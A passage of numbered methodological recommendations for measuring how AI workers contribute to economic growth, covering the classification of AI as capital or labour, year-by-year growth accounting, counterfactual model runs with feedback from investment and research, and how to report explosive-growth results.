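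3. Decide how to classify AI workers and report the results both ways. A chip that runs an AI worker is capital in the national accounts, but it does the work of labour. If all the extra workers in the tenfold example were AI systems and the economist counted them as capital, capital's share in growth accounting would rise from 27 to 68 per cent and labour's would fall to zero. No chip should count under both headings.

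4. Do the growth accounting year by year with updated elasticities, since AI could change them quickly. Then split TFP into formal research, learning by doing, economies of scale and other sources as far as the data allow. Whatever the economist can't explain should stay unexplained instead of going to research by default.

5. Build a model that reproduces the path, with separate switches for AI in research, AI in all other work, and investment above its previous trend. Three switches give eight combinations. Running all eight supplies the results for adding each cause alone, removing each one and averaging over every order.

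6. Run each combination twice, once with the other inputs following their original paths and once with investment and research free to respond. The difference can be large. In the tenfold example, output without better technology rises tenfold if capital follows its original path. If capital instead falls until it has the same ratio to output as before, output rises only 4.8-fold, and the loss from removing technology grows from 69 to 87 per cent.

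7. Repeat the runs with different elasticities of substitution, returns to research and limits on parallel work. The returns to research deserve particular attention, because existing estimates come mostly from periods when growth was fairly steady. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring those returns away from such steady growth as a task for future research, along with estimating whether AI progress can sustain itself once economic feedback is included.

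8. Report the shares from each method with their ranges, the date when growth passes 30 per cent in each run, and the strength of each feedback loop over time. Report separately how much an extra dollar and an extra AI worker would add in each activity, including the benefits to other firms. If removing AI from research delays explosive growth by two years and removing it from other work prevents it altogether, readers need to see both results, because a single percentage could hide the difference.
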